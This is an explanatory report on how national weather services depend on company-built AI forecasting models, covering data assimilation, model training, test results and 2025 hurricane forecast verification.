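# Public dependence on privately developed AI for weather forecasting

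## How public weather forecasting works

National weather services, such as the National Weather Service in the United States and the Met Office in Britain, are government bodies that observe the atmosphere, calculate how it will change, and issue forecasts and warnings to the whole country. Many also use global forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body through which European states share the cost of science and computing. From the 1950s until recently, computer programs calculated forecasts by solving physical equations for the motion and heat of the air. Since 2022, technology companies including Google, Huawei and Nvidia have built neural networks that learn to forecast from records of past weather, and some public agencies now use company models in their own forecasts and warnings. Companies supply some stages of a forecast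 and governments supply others, so the public's dependence on companies has to be judged separately for each stage.

### Observations and the analysis

Every forecast begins with measurements. According to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes around 60 million of them available to its forecasting system. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest. Meteorologists need these direct readings to calibrate the satellite data, because satellites record radiation rather than temperature or humidity.

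Governments have paid for nearly all the observations used in weather forecasting. Over the past 25 years, much of the most important data has come from microwave and infrared instruments run by agencies such as EUMETSAT (Europe's weather-satellite agency), NASA, the China Meteorological Administration and NOAA, the US agency that contains the National Weather Service. Governments also own almost all the balloon stations, according to the head of an AI weather startup interviewed for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026), a study of 18 US forecasters and meteorologists. But four US companies collect upper-air or global observations for NOAA by radar, balloon and satellite, and Connecticut Public (2024) reported that buying such data sometimes costs the agencies less than operating the satellites themselves.

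Even 60 million observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured, and each one carries some error. Weather centres therefore start with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which already covers the whole globe, and adjust it to fit the new measurements. This step is called data assimilation. It produces the analysis, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* calls the "best possible estimate" of the present state, and the next forecast starts from there. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives the example of a 12:00 analysis, which forecasters make by taking the six-hour forecast that started at 06:00 and correcting it with the 12:00 observations.

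The arithmetic is easiest to see with a single, invented temperature. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of half a degree. Then:

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = (forecast error)² ÷ [(forecast error)² + (observation error)²]

Here K is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, so the analysis is 11.6 °C, nearer to the more reliable thermometer. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation, does this weighing for the whole atmosphere at once. It repeatedly adjusts the starting point of a short forecast until the forecast agrees closely with observations spread over space and time, while respecting physical laws. Twice a day in 2013, ECMWF used 11 to 13 million observations to correct 80 million variables. According to Isaksen (2013), this step took about as much computing as the ten-day forecast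 itself. Because there are several unknowns for each observation, the system needs the earlier forecast to fill the gaps.

### The model run, the forecaster and the warning

A physics-based model calculates a forecast from the analysis in small time steps. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to work out how each value will change over the next few minutes, given the values in the neighbouring boxes, then repeats the calculation from the result. A ten-day forecast with ten-minute steps takes 1,440 rounds. The model uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the boxes to capture. Martin and Lin note that the best models of this kind take hours to run even on the agencies' supercomputers.

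A single forecast run does not show how uncertain it is. Centres therefore also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period from slightly different starting points, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the forecasts differ. ECMWF produces some of the variation in starting points during data assimilation, by making several analyses in parallel with slightly altered observations and model settings.

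National services then combine the global output with their own observations and regional models, and their forecasters judge which model to trust, how the terrain will affect the wind or rain, and whether the danger justifies a warning. In the United States, central offices maintain the observations and models, while regional and local offices use the results to advise emergency managers. Physics-based models remain part of this work. In November 2026 the National Weather Service began using a new one that updates hourly over North America, and its director, Ken Graham, said the added precision helps forecasters issue better warnings, according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026). National services issue the official warnings. Even Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which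 presents a company model for hurricanes, refers readers to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

### Free forecasts and private products

The National Weather Service (2017) gives an economic reason and a safety reason why governments built their own forecasting systems instead of buying them. Observing networks and global models need large investment and close coordination, and would not necessarily earn a company a profit. Warnings should also reach every community, including those that could not pay. The agency cites a survey in which US households valued weather information at about $280 a year each, or more than $30 billion in total. What people say they would pay is an imprecise measure, but the total is many times the $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue that private weather-service providers earned in 2015.

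Private forecasters built their businesses on the public system. After the Second World War, meteorologists returning from the US Air Force and Navy set up as consultants, and in 1948 the Weather Bureau, the forerunner of the National Weather Service, told its offices not to offer "individualized services" that competed with them. The Service's policies of 1978 and 1991 reserved specialised work for companies, and in the 1990s a federal rule required agencies to release data without restriction for no more than the cost of preparing and distributing them, according to the National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003). A company could take a free public forecast and sell what it lacked, such as the expected wind at a single wind farm.

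Selling a rival global forecast was much harder. In the mid to late 2010s, the four US companies with global observations all tried to build their own models, but several of Martin and Lin's interviewees said these struggled even to match NOAA's. "NOAA puts out a pretty damn good product for free," one of them remarked. The companies sold their observations to the agencies instead. Computing was also an obstacle because few companies could dedicate a supercomputer to a global physics-based model. AI weather models have removed that obstacle, which has allowed companies with no weather satellites or balloons of their own to enter the field by building models.

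### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

An AI weather model also moves forward in steps, but it uses a neural network instead of equations of motion written in by its developers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. It takes the present state of the atmosphere as input and predicts the next state, often six hours later. The program then feeds that prediction back in as the new input. If each step covers six hours, a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

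Developers find the weights by training. They feed in the recorded atmosphere at one moment, measure the error in the output against the record for six hours later, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If x(t) is the state at time t and f is the network with weights w, they search for the w that minimizes the average of [f(x(t); w) − x(t + 6 h)]² over decades of weather. This takes a great deal of computing because they must repeat these steps an enormous number of times, each time calculating how every weight contributed to the error. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms.

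Running the finished model requires none of this searching. Google DeepMind produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a TPU, Google's AI chip. NOAA's AI counterpart to the GFS, its global physics-based model, uses up to 99.7 percent less computing than the original, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). *AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction*, a text of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, says that training needs significant data and computation, but that rapid runs could open forecasting to services that never had the resources for a model of their own.

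These savings apply only to the model run. At ECMWF in 2013, data assimilation took about half the computing for a single forecast, so even a model run that required no computing would have cut the total by only about half.

AI models take little computing power to run, which makes large ensembles possible. Google DeepMind's system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025, the same number as global physics-based models, and 1,000 in 2026, to catch rare events such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. But a larger ensemble does not necessarily measure uncertainty better. A meteorologist at an AI weather startup asked Martin and Lin what distribution of possible weather such a set of forecasts samples. Meteorologists know the typical errors of physics-based models well, but interviewees had seen AI models produce oddities such as stationary waves with no physical cause.

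An agency that receives someone else's weights can also adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on new data. This takes far less computing than training from scratch because the network has already learned most of what it needs. *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, describes how NOAA tried both approaches with GraphCast, an early Google DeepMind model. For one system, NOAA staff fine-tuned Google DeepMind's weights on recent NOAA analyses and saved the weights at several points to obtain the 31 members of an ensemble. For the other, they kept GraphCast's design but trained it from scratch on NOAA's own data. Both systems predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms better than the GFS but made the storms too weak. The version trained from scratch had this problem somewhat less.

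### Public data, used twice

Training an AI weather model requires a long and consistent record of the atmosphere. Old analyses are not consistent, because every upgrade of the assimilation system changes their character. Scientists fix this with reanalysis, in which they apply one assimilation system to decades of old observations. The most important example is ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ECMWF describes it as an hourly record from January 1940 onward, on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 levels, which comes to more than 750,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere. The EU paid for ERA5, and ECMWF built it on the forecasting system it was running in 2016 (Hersbach 2020).

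The first prominent AI models from Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia all learned from ERA5. A meteorologist at a technology company described this to Martin and Lin as "a model training a model". The description is fair because a physics-based model fills the gaps between the observations in ERA5. A network that learns from ERA5 therefore also learns indirectly from decades of public work on atmospheric physics.

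These models also need public data each time they make a live forecast. ERA5 runs five days behind the present (Hersbach, 2023, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*), so a model that started from it would need a six-day forecast to predict tomorrow's weather. Operators commonly start from the current analysis of ECMWF or of NOAA's GFS instead. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) examines a problem this causes. The live analyses differ slightly from ERA5, and the differences can grow as the model repeatedly takes its own output as input, so forecasts may be worse than tests that start from ERA5 suggest.

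Developers are now trying to make AI models less dependent on public analyses. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a model that starts a new forecast every hour from live satellite images, though Google still combines these with an ECMWF analysis. ECMWF has built a prototype that needs neither analysis nor reanalysis. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and produces a forecast within minutes of the newest data arriving. It still relies on ECMWF's system for collecting and preparing observations. A company with a model of this kind could forecast without the public analysis, but it would still need observations, most of which governments produce.

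### What dependence means

Dependence on a supplier is how much public forecasts would worsen, before a substitute was in place, if the supplier were lost or changed its terms. A service may use a company's model every day and depend on it very little if its own model is nearly as good and already running. The time needed to find a substitute matters as much as how far forecasts would worsen.

A public agency can depend on others for input data, the trained model, computing or skilled staff, and the degree of dependence may differ for each. For example, Google DeepMind released the weights of WeatherNext 2 in August 2026, and anyone may download and run them subject to a licence. A small national service that downloaded them has its own copy and could keep running the model if the download page disappeared. It would still depend on other public bodies for input data, because its starting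 analysis would come from ECMWF or NOAA. Computing would be a modest problem, since a compact version of the model runs on a single chip in a free online notebook, although both the chip and the notebook belong to Google.

Retraining the model would be harder. The service could obtain ERA5, but it might lack both the computing power to train a global model and staff who had done it before. Without retraining, it could not easily correct a systematic error or adapt the model to a new analysis system, and it would fall behind as better models appeared elsewhere. The effects of its dependence would therefore emerge over years. NOAA is in a stronger position because it has already trained a model with GraphCast's design on its own data. A service that relied on a closed model would be in a weaker position, because the owner keeps the weights and delivers only forecasts. If the owner stopped delivery,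 the service would lose the forecasts the same day.

### Chronology, 2022 to late 2026

- 2022: Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind produce the first wave of AI weather models from large technology companies.
- 2023: *Science* publishes the GraphCast paper.
- January 2024: The American Meteorological Society holds the conference that Martin and Lin identify as a turning point in meteorologists' interest.
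- 2025 hurricane season: The US National Hurricane Center uses Google's cyclone model in its forecasting.
- October 2025: Google puts WeatherNext 2 into operation.
- 17 December 2025: NOAA launches its own suite of global AI models.
- 6 August 2026: Google DeepMind releases the code and weights of WeatherNext 2 and of its cyclone model.
- 3 September 2026: Google launches WeatherNext 3.
- 3 November 2026: ECMWF presents its real-time prototype for forecasting directly from observations.
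- Early November 2026: The National Weather Service puts its new regional physics-based model into operation.

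## Tests on past weather

Developers first test an AI weather model on past weather. They train it on several decades of reanalysis, hold back the most recent years, then compare its forecasts for those years with the record. Technology companies built their reputation in weather forecasting on these tests. How much a model outperforms the public alternatives also gives a first estimate of how much worse public forecasts would be without it.

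### How the standard test works

In *GraphCast* (2022), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained candidate models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and used 2016 and 2017 to choose between designs. They did not look at later data until the design was final. Without this rule, developers could keep trying designs on the test years until one happened to score well on them. The team then retrained the chosen design on data through 2017 and tested it on 2018.

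The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[average of (forecast − outcome)²]

The average covers the whole globe, and squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Testers calculate the score separately for each variable, height and lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. For single forecasts, the baseline is usually HRES, the high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, or 1,380 targets. A headline such as "better on 90 percent of targets" counts these comparisons without showing how much better the forecasts were, and it gives the temperature ten kilometres up as much weight as the temperature at the ground.

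These tests normally compare forecasts with an analysis rather than with instrument readings. Testers often score AI models against ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own operational analysis, so that small differences between the two datasets don't count against either. ERA5's analyses for midnight and noon include observations made up to nine hours later, while ECMWF's HRES forecasts start from an analysis with only three hours of later data. An AI forecast started from ERA5 at midnight would therefore use some information from the period it was meant to predict. Lam and colleagues instead started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when both datasets include observations made up to three hours later.

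### FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather

Before 2022, most neural networks for global weather worked on grids too coarse to represent a hurricane. In *FourCastNet*, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) used a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 30 kilometres at the equator. The team came from Nvidia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several universities. Their model predicted 20 variables and took about 16 hours to train on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Its errors were comparable to those of ECMWF's model up to three days ahead and somewhat larger after that. Later that year, in a second paper titled *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) cut the training time to 67 minutes by using 3,072 chips.

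Huawei's Pangu-Weather outperformed ECMWF's model on this kind of test before the end of 2022. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) treated the atmosphere as a three-dimensional block rather than a stack of flat maps, so the network could learn how air at different heights interacts. They also trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The longer steps limit the errors that build up each time a model takes its own output as input, because a seven-day forecast needs 28 six-hour steps but only seven 24-hour steps. Each network took about 15 days to train on 192 Nvidia V100 chips.

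One standard measure is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, with roughly half the atmosphere's mass below it. In five-day forecasts of this height, Pangu-Weather's error was equivalent to about 30 metres, compared with 34 for ECMWF's operational forecast and 49 for FourCastNet. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, as published in *Nature*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported better results than ECMWF's on every variable they tested.

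### GraphCast step by step

GraphCast also uses a 0.25-degree grid, which has 721 by 1,440 points. Each point has five surface variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six variables at each of 37 heights, such as wind and humidity. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for the globe. A forecast runs as follows:

1. The program loads the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing.
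2. An encoder condenses the million grid points onto a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe.
3. The network passes information between linked mesh points 16 times. Some links join close neighbours and others cross long distances, so conditions in one region can quickly affect the result for another.
4. A decoder converts the mesh back to the grid as a predicted change, and the program adds this change to the present state to get the state six hours ahead.
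5. The program feeds the new state back in, together with the one before it, and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one TPU.

Training reduced a weighted version of the squared error, called the loss:

loss = average over dates, steps and grid points of Σ s × w × a × (forecast − ERA5 value)²

The sum covers all 227 variables. The factor a is the area that the grid point represents. The factor s puts the variables on a common scale by accounting for how much each normally changes in six hours. The developers chose the weights, w. They tuned those for the surface variables so that the model performed about equally well on all variables, which gave two-metre temperature a weight of 1 and each of the other surface variables 0.1. They weighted the levels above the surface by air pressure, so errors in the thin upper air counted for little.

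The team trained GraphCast to predict only one six-hour step ahead for the first 300,000 updates. Over the last 11,000, they lengthened the forecasts from two steps to twelve (three days) to reduce the errors that accumulate when the model uses its own forecasts as input. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs.

GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES on 90.3 percent of the 1,380 targets. For the 500 hPa height, its error was about 7 to 14 percent smaller. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, where the levels at 50 hPa and above carried only 0.66 percent of the weight in GraphCast's training loss. A model's strengths therefore depend partly on how its developer weighted the loss, and a national weather service that adopts the model can't change that weighting unless it can retrain the model.

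Lam and colleagues also measured how the age of a model's training data affects its accuracy. In forecasts of the 500 hPa height for 2021, a version of GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES, but versions trained on more recent data did better.

### Blurred forecasts and ensembles

Training a model to minimise squared error favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns with winds of 30 metres per second and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,800 if it is wrong, or 900 on average. A forecast of 15 metres per second for both towns has an error of 450 whichever town the storm hits. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though the storm cannot bring moderate wind to both towns.

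On a global map, this effect blurs the forecast more as the lead time grows. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues smoothed each model's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still did better on 88 percent of targets, so most of its advantage did not come from blurring, although its maps remained smoother than actual weather.

Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast, produces many sharp forecasts instead of one blurred average. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, the model starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, guided by the two previous states. Different noise produces a different forecast, so repeating the process gives an ensemble. One 15-day forecast takes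 about eight minutes on a TPU, and several chips can produce the ensemble's forecasts in parallel.

Testers score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, reports that GenCast scored better than ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets in tests on 2019 weather. The team also turned GraphCast into an ensemble by slightly changing its starting conditions, but this version beat ECMWF's on only 27 percent of targets. The scoring method subtracts a measure of the spread among an ensemble's members, because otherwise an ensemble would score best by crowding all its members around one central value.

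Google DeepMind trained FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, using the CRPS as the loss, so that training directly rewards a realistic range of outcomes. FGN combines four separately trained networks and varies each with small learned disturbances. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares FGN with a version of GenCast set up for live forecasting.

### The public models

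ECMWF responded with its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its encoder and decoder are similar to GraphCast's, but it has a transformer, the type of network used in language models, between them (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS*, 2024). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses. Lang and colleagues checked AIFS forecasts against analyses and direct observations and reported high skill for the upper air, surface weather and cyclone tracks.

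ECMWF made AIFS operational in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025) and added a 51-member ensemble in July (*Beyond Resolution*, 2025). *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a version that also predicts ocean waves. Its errors in wave height were about 10 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, which is equivalent to gaining roughly a day of lead time.

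Researchers at public institutions have also built a competitive ensemble with modest computing. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came from the French institute INRIA, ECMWF and the University of Colorado. The team first trained a model that makes a single forecast, then added a network that turns that forecast into a range of realistic weather states. ArchesWeatherGen beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all the headline variables of WeatherBench, a shared benchmark. But its grid spacing is 1.5 degrees, or about 170 kilometres at the equator, which is too coarse for most local warnings.

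*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared two Google DeepMind ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using surface temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS was 25 percent lower than ECMWF's for WeatherNext 2 and 17 percent lower for the live version of GenCast. A standard statistical correction, which many national services apply in some form before they issue a forecast, cut the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble by 14 percent. For everyday temperatures, a service that lost WeatherNext 2 could therefore recover more than half of the model's advantage by using this correction, which needs no neural network.

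A weather service that lost the best company model would probably turn to the best public AI model, so the comparison between those two matters most for dependence. Wessel and colleagues did not include AIFS. Two other comparisons of company models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the same month also left it out: *Beyond the record* (2026), by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues. ECMWF already runs an AI ensemble, so the results of all three probably overstate what Europe would lose without company models. Another company's model might also serve as a substitute. Nvidia's director of climate simulation research, quoted in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Open Road In AI Weather Forecasting*, said that an open model the company introduced in January 2026 outperforms GenCast across more than 70 variables.

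### Extreme weather

Weather warnings concern rare events, which have little effect on a global average and may fall outside the range of the training data. The WMO's text on AI forecasting described the models' performance on extreme events as still unknown. Researchers have since tested the models on storms and on record temperatures and winds.

For tropical cyclones, AI models have generally predicted the path better than the strength. Pathak and colleagues ran 100 FourCastNet forecasts of Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a category 5 hurricane in about three days in 2018. The forecasts followed its track and much of its intensification but underestimated a sharp drop in pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues, at INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared two newer AI models, FGN and GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90 percent of the storms,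 FGN gave the true position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted wind more accurately.

Part of the problem comes from the training data, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, did not remove the error. To address this, Google also trained its cyclone model, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, on a database of historical storms. Unusual tracks have caused difficulty too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) covers storms from 2020 to 2024 and finds that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better overall than physics-based models but did worse on typhoons that turned abruptly, such as Khanun in 2023.

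The broadest evidence that AI models forecast extremes less accurately than physics-based models comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for every grid point and calendar month, then looked for later values that broke these records. In 2020 alone they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring points in the same heatwave counted separately. HRES forecast the records more accurately than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble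 extrapolating beyond their training data and advised against relying on them alone for early warnings.

Other researchers objected to the comparison. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi give an average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES gives one possible outcome, which can be extreme. Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme puts an average at a disadvantage. Suppose a forecast of 38 °C is correct on average, but the actual temperature varies by a few degrees either way. On the days that reached 42 °C, the forecast will be four degrees too low, and selecting hotter days will make the apparent error larger. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern.

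Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by also testing cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and HRES again did better. But the result depends on how testers weigh misses against false alarms. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), HRES predicts records much more often than AI models do. It tends to score better when testers look only at extremes that occurred, while AI models generally score better when false alarms count more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical adjustment to every model before scoring it, and finds that GraphCast and FuXi then contain the most information about extremes in most settings.

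Ensembles allow a more direct test because they give a probability that a record will be broken. Wessel and colleagues assessed these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble, and of which it therefore gave forecasters no warning. The table shows results for surface temperature over land in 2022. The first two columns of figures show the reduction in error compared with ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble three days ahead, and the last covers lead times up to five days.

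| Ensemble | All temperatures (CRPS) | Heat records (Brier score) | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | baseline | baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, live version | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction removes most of the complete misses, partly by predicting too many records. The company models still lead on the Brier score, which also penalises false alarms.

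Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen, on events further beyond the historical record. The AI models' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew as heat exceeded the old record by wider margins, but for wind it shrank with wider margins and longer lead times.

Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles trained on the same data to have similar trouble predicting record-breaking weather. For heat, the two later studies contradict this, although both cover only a single year. The earlier warning still applies to single forecasts from models trained to minimize squared error, including the single-forecast version of ECMWF's own AIFS. These forecasts will usually be too cool on record-hot days, whether a company or a public agency trained the model.

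The hardest cases are "gray swans", extreme events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains none. Chalumeau and colleagues list a 2025 study of gray-swan cyclones by Sun and colleagues among those that found serious shortcomings in AI models. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explores this idea.

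### Live data and the value to forecasters

Tests on past weather differ from daily forecasting. In their tests, GraphCast and the original GenCast started from ERA5, which is not available in time for a live forecast. Wessel and colleagues came closer to live conditions by using forecasts that started from ECMWF's operational analyses. But no test on archived data can show whether a forecast would have reached the forecaster on time, or how a model would perform if a satellite failed or ECMWF changed its analysis system.

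Lam and colleagues, Price and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all left rain out of their main scores because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable. The figures of 90 and 97 percent therefore do not measure how well the models forecast rain, the variable that matters most for flood warnings.

The choice of reference data can also change the ranking. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, some models ranked differently depending on whether the researchers treated ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Weather station readings avoid this problem, and Wessel and colleagues found that station data supported their results for heat.

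Price and colleagues estimated the value of forecasts to a simplified user. In their example, preparing for extreme heat costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of the heat exceeds 5 percent. For forecasts one day ahead, GenCast gave this user 1.9 times as much of the benefit of a perfect forecast as ECMWF's ensemble did. But a forecaster at a national weather service already has ECMWF's ensemble, regional models and local observations, so a company model is worth only what it adds to these. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, adding Google's cyclone model to a weighted average of other models made the average substantially more accurate.

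## Hurricane forecasts in real time

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish a new forecast for each active storm every six hours, using whatever guidance has arrived by then. The Center, part of the National Weather Service, first used AI weather models for these forecasts in 2025. That season it scored Google's cyclone model by the same rules as its other guidance, so the results show how a company's forecasts compared with public ones under working conditions.

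### How the Hurricane Center scores forecasts

An official forecast gives the position of a storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, the Center compares each forecast with the "best track", its smoothed reconstruction of what the storm did. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind, in knots (nautical miles per hour), whether the forecast was too high or too low.

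Some storms are easier to predict than others, so a small error may only mean an easy year. In their *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) therefore also calculate skill against a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a statistical model called CLIPER5, which predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behavior of past storms. It uses no data on the current state of the atmosphere. A similar model is the baseline for intensity. From 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67 percent of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23 percent at five days. Measuring skill relative to CLIPER5 therefore adjusts less well for a season's difficulty at long range.

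For Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead in 2025, the average error was 191.0 nautical miles for the baseline, 78.9 for NOAA's GFS, 49.2 for the official forecast and 41.4 for Google's cyclone model. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) ÷ 191.0, or 74 percent, compared with 78 percent for Google's model and 59 percent for the GFS. Google's four-point lead over the official forecast corresponds to a 16 percent smaller average error, 77 kilometres instead of 91.

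These averages cover the 135 forecasts for which every model in the comparison was available. Over all 148 official forecasts at that lead time, the official error was 53.4 nautical miles. Comparing Google's 41.4 with that figure would exaggerate its lead by half, because the two averages cover different forecasts. Using the same forecasts for every model avoids this problem, but a model's score does not suffer when its forecast is missing, because the comparison drops that forecast for all models. To be included, a model must have been available at least two-thirds of the time.

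The official forecast based on conditions at 12:00 UTC is due at 15:00, but the GFS run that starts from those conditions finishes at about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run and shift it so that the storm's predicted position at 12:00 matches its observed position. The scores below are for guidance that was ready in time, including runs adjusted this way.

### Track forecasts in 2025

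The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues. HCCA is one of the Center's consensus aids, which combine several models. It weights each model by its past performance and corrects for known biases.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 48 h | Atlantic, 72 h | Atlantic, 120 h | E. Pacific, 48 h | E. Pacific, 72 h | E. Pacific, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
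| Official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google's cyclone model | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| HCCA consensus | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| NOAA physics-based ensemble mean | 68.4 | 100.4 | 192.3 | 51.4 | 77.3 | 165.2 |
| GFS | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
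| CLIPER5 baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 149.0 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 135 | 103 | 59 | 116 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, Google's model slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. The two were nearly level at 96 hours, and both the official forecast and HCCA outperformed Google's model at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model was about level with the official forecast for the first 36 hours, then outperformed it from 48 to 120 hours. Its largest percentage lead came at 96 hours, when its average error of 56.7 nautical miles was 27 percent smaller than the official forecast's 77.8.

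The samples are small, particularly at long range. Forecasters issue a new forecast for the same storm every six hours, so the 59 Atlantic forecasts at five days come from only a few storms, and one badly forecast hurricane can change the average. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's model was not yet available. The fifth Pacific storm, Erick, strengthened much more than the official forecast had predicted and hit southern Mexico in June as a category 3 hurricane. Because Erick was left out, the scores don't show whether Google's model would have given a better warning.

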